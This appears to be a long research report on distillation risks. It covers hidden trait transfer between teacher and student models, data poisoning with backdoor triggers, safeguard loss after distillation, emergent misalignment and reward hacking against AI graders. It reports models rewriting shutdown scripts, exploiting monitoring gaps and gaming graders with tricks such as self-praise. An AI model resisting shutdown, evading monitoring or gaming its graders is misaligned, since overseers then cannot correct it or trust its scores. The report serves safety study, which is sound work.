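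Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer of preferences to "divergence tokens", the few places in a list where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared with the same frequencies. Small Pythia models trained on the random numbers still acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as those trained on the teacher's own numbers. For OLMo models, the figure was only 5% to 36%.

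So for some models, much of the hidden signal is how often each number appears. A statistician could find it by comparing the data with numbers from an otherwise identical teacher without the trait. This would be much harder for an inspector who didn't know which trait to look for or didn't have such a teacher.

### Is it only a side effect of one training method?

Most experiments on open-weight models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute than full fine-tuning. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose rank limits how many independent directions each table of weights can change in. Full fine-tuning can change every weight without this limit.

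In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA. They varied the rank and found that transfer was weak at very low ranks, strongest in the middle and weak again at high ranks. Transfer disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences with full fine-tuning in three models.

Nief and colleagues also changed the system prompt. They trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default prompt, which states the model's name and maker. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 12.9% with no prompt. Without this training, the model mentioned them in 8.9% of its answers.

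In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied directly to Nief and colleagues in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on chose cats 87% of the time, compared with only 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

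Full fine-tuning needed more data. The preference transferred strongly with 500,000 different lists, but adding more copies of the same lists did not have the same effect. Tang and colleagues separately found transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model.

The reply shows that the effect isn't a LoRA artifact, because it also appears without LoRA. But Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their results are better evidence that transfer can happen than that it usually does. They also tested their students under the same default system prompt as in training, so they didn't challenge the finding that a different prompt can make the effect disappear. That finding could make the trait less risky, because it may never appear in ordinary use, or harder to detect, because it may appear only under a prompt that the developer didn't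 test.

Researchers also disagree about whether limiting how much the student changes helps prevent the effect. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps the student's output close to the base model's early in training, then gradually relaxes this constraint. It greatly reduced the transfer of traits while keeping much of the improvement on the intended task. However, Feng and colleagues found that penalizing changes to the weights made transfer stronger. Both results may be correct, since the two methods restrain different things at different times, but a developer can't assume that limiting the student's changes makes training safer.

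### Transfer between different models

Later experiments found that a teacher model can pass on a trait even when the student does not share its starting weights. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small student models on numbers generated by teachers with a favorite animal, then counted how many students preferred that animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Typical gain among those students |
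|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains are in percentage points of probability for the teacher's animal. Preferences pass between different models, but usually so weakly that a smaller study could easily miss the effect. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after the students had trained for so long that they had become worse at ordinary language.

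With on-policy distillation, however, Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including between two generations of Qwen. A teacher with this preference can give "bear" a slightly higher probability at every position in the student's text, even if the word never appears there.

This signal is easier to explain than the one in the numbers. In a related test with a small Pythia teacher and a larger Pythia student, the researchers left animal names out of the comparison, and almost none of the preference transferred. A person who read only the text would still have missed the signal, because it was in the probabilities.

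Ordinary writing can also pass a preference from one model family to another. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes how normal-looking text can transfer positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City or Stalin. Feng and colleagues explain that in a similar method, called phantom transfer, an AI grader removes even subtle signs of the preference, but follow-up work found that some traces remain. People and AI graders can often identify the preference from these traces. The preference is therefore easier to detect in this kind of text than in numbers, though a quick check may miss it.

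### What this means for DeepSeek

Many of DeepSeek's student models start from the same base model as their teachers. R1 shared one with the model that wrote most of its fine-tuning data, and V3.2 shares one with its specialists. These pairs meet the theorem's condition that teacher and student have the same starting weights, but not its condition that training is a single small step, because DeepSeek trained them for much longer.

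Suppose a specialist programming model has learned to exploit weak tests as well as to write good code. Even if DeepSeek removed every example of cheating from the specialist's output, the final model might still pick up some of the tendency from the correct programs. The chess experiment makes this plausible, but nobody has shown that a hidden trait passed between DeepSeek's models in this way.

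R1's fine-tuning set was large enough to take the possibility seriously, since it exceeded the 500,000 examples that were enough for Feng and colleagues. However, they used a much smaller model, and all their examples came from a teacher with the same strong, artificial preference. R1's examples came from several sources and covered many subjects. That variety might weaken a hidden signal, or the text might carry a trait more visibly than numbers do. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much the effect matters in commercial training.

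If DeepSeek trained on answers from Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as the companies and anonymous sources allege, its models almost certainly had different starting weights from those two. The theorem doesn't apply to models with different starting weights, and the experiments suggest that any hidden transfer between them through unrelated text would be weak. DeepSeek's models could still learn Claude's opinions or writing style from what Claude wrote, which people can read. The same applies to the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

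Companies that build on the same open-weight model may be the ones that most often meet the theorem's condition. If one company fine-tunes a Qwen model and another trains a copy of the same Qwen model on the fine-tuned model's output, both models start from the same weights, even if the companies have never worked together.

### Answers altered to spoil distillation

In the cases so far, the teacher's developer was not trying to influence the student, but a company that suspects a rival of copying its model may want to. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues changed how a teacher chose its words so that its reasoning would be less useful for training. Students trained on the altered reasoning did much worse on mathematics problems than students trained on ordinary reasoning, while the teacher lost little accuracy.

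In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA and its partners similarly advised developers to alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Anthropic had already said in February it was working on ways to make its models' output less useful for illicit distillation without making it worse for legitimate customers.

That last condition is difficult to meet, because a company has to guess who is distilling. If it guesses wrong, a paying customer gets worse answers and may never find out why. Even a correct guess could harm other people. If DeepSeek passed its customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic says, any altered answers would have reached those customers too.

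The defense is also likely to work better against some uses than others, because a distiller can discard wrong answers if it has an answer key, but it has no such key for essays or an AI grader's grades. The experiments also tested students whose developers didn't know about the alteration. A developer that expects it might compare several teachers or test a small student first.

### How few documents can change a model?

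Data poisoning means adding training data to give a model a particular fault. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned data an attacker would need. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase.

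About 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data. Many people had expected an attacker to need a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. The fault they chose was harmless and very simple, and it is unclear whether so few documents could cause a more complicated one or affect a much larger model.

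Spot checks look weak when so few examples are faulty. If 250 of R1's 804,745 fine-tuning examples were faulty, a person who read 1,000 of the examples at random would have about a 27% chance of seeing at least one faulty example. The person would also have to recognize the fault, and in the number experiments the data contained nothing that a reader could have identified as a fault.

Altering a model's answers to protect it, as an American company might, is much milder than planting a backdoor. But a developer that trains on those answers without permission probably can't ask the company what it changed. If the developer then publishes the weights of its new model, the alteration can also affect anyone who downloads it, including the American companies that build products on Chinese open models.

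## Do safeguards survive when one model learns from another?

Safeguards often weaken when one model learns from another. Few tests show whether the teacher model's output caused this or the developer did too little safety training.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to models that other companies distill from Claude without permission. It also said that such a model can gain dangerous abilities, for example in biology or hacking, from exchanges that contain little about either subject.

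Anthropic bases the claim about dangerous abilities on its own research, but doesn't say in its report which models it trained, how it tested them or how they scored. The report describes no test for the claim about safeguards. In February, Anthropic had written more cautiously that such models were "unlikely to retain those safeguards", also without reporting a test.

### How safeguards get lost

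Some safeguards are external filters, separate programs or models that run on the provider's computers and check requests and replies. DeepSeek's filter for R1, for example, searched each user's message for certain keywords. If it found one, it sent the conversation to V3, which checked it against eleven written rules and could have the answer withdrawn. A student model that trains on R1's text doesn't get this filter, and neither does anyone who downloads R1.

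A student model could copy its teacher's trained refusals, but only if they appear in its training data. A developer that wants a better programming model collects answers to programming questions, few of which give the teacher a reason to refuse. Filtering can remove the remaining refusals. When DeepSeek kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer, for example, it would have discarded any refusals. Anthropic hasn't published how many of the exchanges it attributes to Chinese companies contained refusals.

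Distillers can also look for a teacher model that refuses fewer requests. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Z.ai tried to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Z.ai employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

The student may also have learned to refuse some requests in earlier training, and further training can weaken those refusals even if every example is harmless. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small assistant models in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They trained one copy of each model only on 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers written by people. They trained another copy on the same data and also taught it to match a larger model's probabilities.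 The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Student | Safety test | Before training | Human answers only | Human answers and teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (3 billion parameters) | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Llama (3 billion parameters) | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma (2 billion) | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma (2 billion) | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
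| Qwen (3 billion) | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen (3 billion) | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

Every student became less safe on both tests, including those trained only on human answers, without a teacher model. In half of the comparisons, these students did slightly worse than the distilled ones. Only Llama's results, and Gemma's on HarmBench, suggest that learning from a teacher did extra damage.

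The format of the examples also mattered. These students trained in chat format, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. When the researchers removed the markers for both teacher and student, the distilled Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose only to 19.2%, though Llama's on HarmBench still reached 29.8%. Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the student's format, but in their figures Llama and Gemma lost little safety when only the student used the chat format. The combination of the teacher's and student's formats therefore seems to matter more.

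### Can a student learn to refuse?

Adding refusals to the training data sometimes works. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers altered a teacher's internal activity so that it refused almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Students that learned from it by on-policy distillation picked up its safety behavior but still answered harmless requests.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result with ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 jailbreak prompts (requests designed to get around a model's refusals) in ten languages. They then trained three student models on its replies and tested them on a different set of prompts.

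The teacher gave an unsafe answer to only 3.1% of the test prompts. Yet Gemma's unsafe rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate rose from 5.7% to 8.3%. A Llama model's rate rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, but repeated runs showed that this increase could have been due to chance.

An AI grader classed about a third of o1-mini's replies as borderline rather than plain refusals. For example, a reply might carefully discuss a sensitive subject but stop short of giving harmful help. A student model trained on such replies might learn to engage with risky requests without learning where to stop. Removing the borderline replies from the training data reduced the damage and, in some cases, reversed it.

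All three students also became worse at grade-school arithmetic, with Gemma's score falling from 60.6% to 53.0%. The training may therefore have damaged their existing skills in general, including their ability to refuse. The researchers didn't train a comparison group on refusals written by people, so the experiment can't show whether a model's refusals are worse to train on.

*DART* (2026) describes another student model that learned its teacher's reasoning but not its limits. The researchers hypothesize that distillation may pass on explicit knowledge more easily than unstated restraint.

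### Safety tests of DeepSeek's models

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. The safest of them, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Agents based on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

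The gap is large, but the comparison doesn't show what caused it, because the systems differed in base model, training data and safety training. Filters may also have widened the gap. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the companies' services, but it could have done this only with open-weight models. CAISI probably tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 through an online service, where filters may have been active.

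CAISI's announcement was also political: in it, the commerce secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But DeepSeek's own tests of R1 support the basic finding. The company wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English about subjects such as crime, discrimination and self-harm, then asked them again with jailbreak instructions added. It used GPT-4o to grade the answers, and the grades matched human ones on more than 95% of a sample.

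| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without DeepSeek's filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 without DeepSeek's filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| V3 with the filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

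Most of R1's protection against jailbreaks came from the filter, which people who download the model don't have. With the filter, R1 rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak questions outright instead of giving a safe answer.

R1 and V3 started from the same base model, so the difference between them must come from later training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than V3, and says R1 had not gone through extensive safety training. DeepSeek trained R1 with a safety grader, but only near the end. Both R1 and V3 had learned from other DeepSeek models, so distillation alone doesn't explain why R1 did worse.

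The result also depends on what counts as unsafe. On HarmBench, R1 without the filter scored 35% for safety, compared with 67% for V3. DeepSeek says R1 did poorly on the test's copyright questions, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World".

CAISI's most recent evaluation devoted to a DeepSeek model, published in May, covered V4 Pro's abilities and cost but not its safeguards (CAISI, 2026). In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) included V4 as a comparison in its safeguard tests. It ran the American models with their filters and the Chinese open-weight models without any, as someone who downloaded them would. Because of this difference, the tests fairly represent what users get but are a poor measure of how well the models themselves learned to refuse.

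GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved writing working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of using Claude's reasoning to train GLM models. If GLM-5.2 was one of them, it still refuses some harmful requests, though CAISI's tests can't show whether it learned to do so from an American model or from Z.ai's own safety training.

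Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which has the newest detailed results, found V4 Pro 0813 substantially safer than the previous version, V4 Pro 0424. Jailbreaks tailored to the new version still lowered its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, and filters recovered 18 to 47 points. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, for the assessment but had no say in the findings.

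The model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant tests without filters and 12% with them. It often recognized this kind of test, so the rates may differ in ordinary use. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese safety group had also found that DeepSeek's latest model could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

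DeepSeek makes its V4 models by on-policy distillation. If it used this method for both versions of V4 Pro, the improvement between them suggests that a distilled model can become much safer when its developer works on safety. DeepSeek has also begun to treat downloads as a separate risk. Under a policy it published on December 3, 2026, a model approved for its online service needs a separate approval before the company releases its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

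### Distilled models compared with their starting points

Testing the same model before and after distillation avoids many of these problems. DeepSeek made this possible by fine-tuning several Qwen and Llama models on R1's examples. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the largest, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the Llama 3.3 model it started from.

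The distilled model was less safe than Llama 3.3 on all four tests of harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell from 52.9% to 46.0% on AirBench, a broad test based on laws and company policies, and from 27.1% to 22.3% on requests for help with cyberattacks. The largest drop, from 70.4% to 43.2%, was on a test of running harmful code. In the fourth test, the models were asked to trick another model with a phishing attack. Llama 3.3 avoided attacking in only 4% of conversations, and the distilled model in none.

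Meta had already trained Llama 3.3 to refuse harmful requests, so the distilled model lost some of its safeguards. But the researchers had no copy of Llama trained on a similar amount of human-written reasoning to compare it with. Budathoki and colleagues' results suggest that such a copy might have lost about as much. Zhou and colleagues themselves suspect that fine-tuning caused the loss, whatever the source of the examples.

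Some of the smaller students had far fewer safeguards to lose. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that two of them started from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which are base models rather than finished assistants. DeepSeek did not document any separate safety training for its distilled models. A lack of safety training would therefore explain weak refusals in these two students, even if distillation itself did no harm.

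*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that, in a Chinese-language test, six of the distilled models correctly identified risky content 74.0% of the time on average, compared with 76.2% for the models they came from. The distilled models' score rose to 83.1% after the researchers gave them extra safety training, which more than made up for the small loss, at least on this test.

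### Dangerous abilities from harmless examples

Anthropic also claims that student models can gain dangerous abilities from exchanges about other subjects. This is plausible because general reasoning helps with many tasks. A student that gets better at planning and checking its work on mathematics problems may also get better at planning a cyberattack.

The phishing test offers some public evidence for this. Zhou and colleagues had an AI grader score how persuasive and skillful each attacker was, from 0 to 5. Llama 3.3 scored 1.61 and the distilled version scored 1.96, even though about three quarters of the distilled version's training examples were reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and code. Llama's few peaceful conversations can explain only about 0.07 of the difference, so the distilled model seems to have become slightly better at attacking, as well as more willing to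 do it.

This is still far from showing that a student can learn to make a biological weapon from conversations about software. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help people with laboratory problems, but could not carry out a complete cyberattack on a live target by itself. Its results don't show where those abilities came from. Finding out would again require comparing copies of a model trained with and without Claude's answers.

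The risk also extends beyond distillation. DeepSeek improved R1's reasoning without a teacher model, using reinforcement learning with answer keys. Any method that makes a model better at solving problems in general could make it more dangerous in the same way.

### Emergent misalignment

Flawed training examples can weaken refusals and also cause harmful behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, with answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. None of the examples were about ethics or politics. Yet when the researchers asked the model open-ended questions about other subjects, it sometimes praised dictators, gave dangerous advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o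 never did.

A control model trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code after the researchers rewrote the requests so that the user wanted the code for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. The model that changed seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the answers.

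Later researchers found the effect with other kinds of data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adding a steering vector for honesty, taken from the original model, lowered the rate to 21–24%.

One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, including malicious ones, and that narrow harmful examples strengthen the malicious ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this. The researchers identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity and blocked them throughout fine-tuning. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.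 Adding the original pattern of activity to a model that had received no harmful training made it misaligned too.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad changes as contested. It also distinguishes emergent misalignment, in which a model may give harmful answers to innocent questions, from a loss of refusals, in which a model helps people who ask for something harmful.

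Checking that an answer works may not be enough for developers that train on another model's output. A program can pass every test and still have a security flaw. DeepSeek's checks on V3.2's coding tasks, for example, confirmed that a fix worked but didn't establish that the code was secure. If a teacher model regularly wrote insecure code, its student could learn other bad behavior besides insecure coding.

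But not every faulty dataset has this effect. The faulty examples in *Self-Instruct* still made GPT-3 more useful. Their defects were mostly ordinary mistakes, whereas the examples in Betley and colleagues' main experiment consistently put the user at risk. A real teacher model would probably mix such answers with many good ones, which could weaken the effect. A security expert could also find the faults in insecure code by reading it, whereas the number lists that carried a preference for owls had no visible fault.

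A developer can also test the finished student for the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures eight kinds of bad behavior before and after fine-tuning, and compares each student with one trained on harmless examples of the same kind. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the same training affected a model's answers to some questions much more than others, so a student could pass a short test and still behave badly elsewhere.

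## What goes wrong when an AI system does the grading?

If a task is hard enough, most of the answers an AI grader approves can be wrong even when the grader is right most of the time. A student that trains against a grader for too long may learn to get higher scores without giving better answers. Using a grader related to the teacher makes both problems harder to notice, because it is likely to share the teacher's preferences and mistakes.

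### How a judgment becomes a training signal

An AI grader can compare two answers and choose the better one. Developers often collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, which gives each answer a number. The gap between two numbers predicts the choice:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A one-point gap means a 73% chance of choosing A, and a three-point gap means 95%. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model's numbers as scores. DeepSeek built R1's helpfulness grader this way, from choices made by V3. It also kept the chosen and rejected answers about equal in length, so that the grader wouldn't simply learn to prefer long answers.

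A grader can also score one answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria that are each worth a set number of points. The score is the points earned divided by the points available. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for recommending an ambulance, 3 for naming possible causes and 2 for plain language. An answer that recommends an ambulance in plain language but names no causes scores 0.7. If the grader wrongly decides that the answer implied a cause, the score rises to 1.

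The simplest use of a grader is as a filter. It accepts or rejects each answer, and the developer fine-tunes the student on the accepted ones.

### Why a good filter fails on hard tasks

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. This sounds like a good filter, but the result depends on how many answers were right to begin with. For 10,000 answers:

| Right before filtering | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right after filtering |
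|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

If p is the share of right answers before filtering, the share afterwards is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p))

When only 1% of the answers are right, a grader that accepts 5% of wrong answers lets through more wrong answers than right ones. For two thirds of the accepted answers to be right again, it would have to accept only 0.45% of wrong answers, one eleventh of that rate. A developer therefore needs a much better grader for problems that the model usually gets wrong, and these are often the problems the developer most wants the model to learn to solve.

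Real graders can be much worse than this one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic graders. In one study, an AI grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to math problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If 10% of answers were right before filtering, only about 22% of the answers it accepted would be right.

Graders also tend to make more mistakes on harder problems. In another study in the review, a grader with no answer key rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers the grader caught fell from 68% to 17%.

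### Random mistakes and exploitable ones

Reinforcement learning can tolerate many random mistakes. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers at random, no kind of wrong answer has an advantage over the others. The grader in the example gives right answers 0.9 points on average and wrong ones 0.05, a gap of 0.85 instead of 1, so training still favors right answers, but more weakly.

In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the scores for 40% of the training questions. A Qwen model's accuracy on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the scores were correct. Other models were more sensitive to reversed scores, and a Llama model's training collapsed when 30% were reversed.

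Mistakes that a student can learn to trigger are much more harmful. In another experiment, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The student ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. This danger is hard to predict from the checker's initial error rate, because a student may rarely use the trick at first and then use it in almost every answer.

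Fooling the grader also earns a larger reward on hard problems. In DeepSeek's group scoring, if the grader accepts only one of 16 answers, that answer gets an advantage of about 3.9, whether it is right or has fooled the grader. If the grader accepts 12, each accepted answer gets only about 0.6.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small Qwen model against several AI graders. The model learned to exploit the graders only on hard problems, where a successful trick received about 2.6 times the advantage it received on easy ones. One grader was more accurate than another on ordinary answers, yet the model exploited it more often because it was easier to fool with the tricks the model tried. The researchers had taught the model these tricks beforehand. When they didn't, the model did not exploit the graders in 300 training steps. The experiment is therefore better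 evidence about which tricks a model will adopt than about how often it will discover one on its own.

### Over-optimization

Over-optimization happens when training keeps raising the grader's score after the answers have stopped getting better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of people because collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then optimized GPT-3 models to score well on the smaller ones. The scores the large model gave rose at first and then fell, even as the scores from the smaller models kept improving.

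Two simple formulas fit the curves. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original, so that a larger d means training has changed the model more. The improvement in the large model's score is

choosing the best of n answers: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The number α reflects how much the small grader helps at first, and β how quickly its mistakes offset that benefit. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2, and the developer generates n answers and keeps the one the grader scores highest. The improvement peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers, and falls to zero when d is 5.

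Larger graders and graders trained on more comparisons gave better results. A larger student gained less from the training than a smaller one, but its performance peaked after about the same amount of change.

The fall after the peak suggests that the grader is systematically wrong about the unusual answers that heavy optimization produces. If its mistakes were only well-behaved random noise, choosing high-scoring answers would bring less improvement than the scores indicated, but it wouldn't make the answers worse. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that what matters most is a grader's accuracy among the best answers, which an average over all answers can hide.

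The same pattern appears with newer models and written rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 training steps, they tested Qwen3 on separate medical questions and had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers. Claude was the stronger grader but cost 20 times as much.

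The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Claude can be wrong too, but if it were only stricter by a constant amount, its score would have risen with the other grader's.

The researchers reduced the problem by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so the student couldn't rely on the same few criteria every time. Claude's science score still fell, but only to about 53%.

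### Better graders and more data

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a stronger grader greatly reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. They looked at the criteria for which a model trained on medical tasks had newly earned credit, and counted the credit as undeserved if three leading models all agreed that it was. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the undeserved share of this new credit rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all the undeserved cases, the criterion asked for two things and the grader gave credit when the answer met only one.

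Even a perfect grader can only apply the rubric it is given. After a model was trained with the stronger grader, judges that used the rubric preferred it to the version from before training, but judges without the rubric preferred the earlier version. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Rubrics like these mostly reward answers for what they include, so a longer answer with more claims can score well even if some are false.

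Collecting more comparisons for a reward model has limits as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 set-up with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. They found that the best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far training may move the student from the original model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If data is the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. With little data, a developer should therefore stop early.

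The formula assumes that the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance. Collecting new comparisons as the student changes can slow over-optimization, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round of retraining the grader helps less than the one before.

### Reward hacking in R1's training

A model learned to exploit the helpfulness grader that DeepSeek used for R1. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a graph of a training run in which the grader's scores rose while the model got worse at problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. DeepSeek explains that if a grader has systematic biases or inaccuracies, the model being trained may learn to write answers that score highly but aren't what people want. DeepSeek doesn't identify the bias that the model exploited.

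This grader was unlikely to detect that the model's reasoning was getting worse. DeepSeek had trained the grader only on questions that didn't require reasoning, and it evaluated only the final summary of each answer. The decline showed up on Codeforces because the problems there have tests that don't depend on the grader. A similar decline in the quality of advice or creative writing would be much easier to miss.

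DeepSeek used the grader only near the end of training, which was a form of early stopping. Early stopping limits the damage from a flawed grader but does not correct the grader, and a developer still needs some outside test to know when to stop.

The bias in *DeepSeek-R1* was unknown. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases by giving a small Qwen model extra points for features such as certain words or praise for its own answer. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bias after 68 to 478 training steps. When the grader rewarded self-praise on health questions, the model's score on a health test fell from 42.8 to 36.1. Training without the planted bias raised the score to 47.4 instead.

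### Graders that favor their own students

A grader can also be biased towards student models trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of the same base model on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against each other.

To measure the bias, they compared how often a student won under its own teacher with how often it won under the other student's teacher:

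bias for one student = (win rate under its own teacher − average of the two win rates) / average of the two win rates

The preference leakage score is the average of this number for the two students. If each student wins 60% of contests judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other's teacher, the score is 20%.

| Teachers, also acting as graders | Mistral students (7 billion parameters) | Qwen students (14 billion parameters) |
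|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For two evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% would mean that each won about 62% of the time when its own teacher graded and 38% when the other's did. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't prove that those graders were fair, because the score measures only differences between two graders. If both favored the same student for the same bad reason, the score would still be zero.

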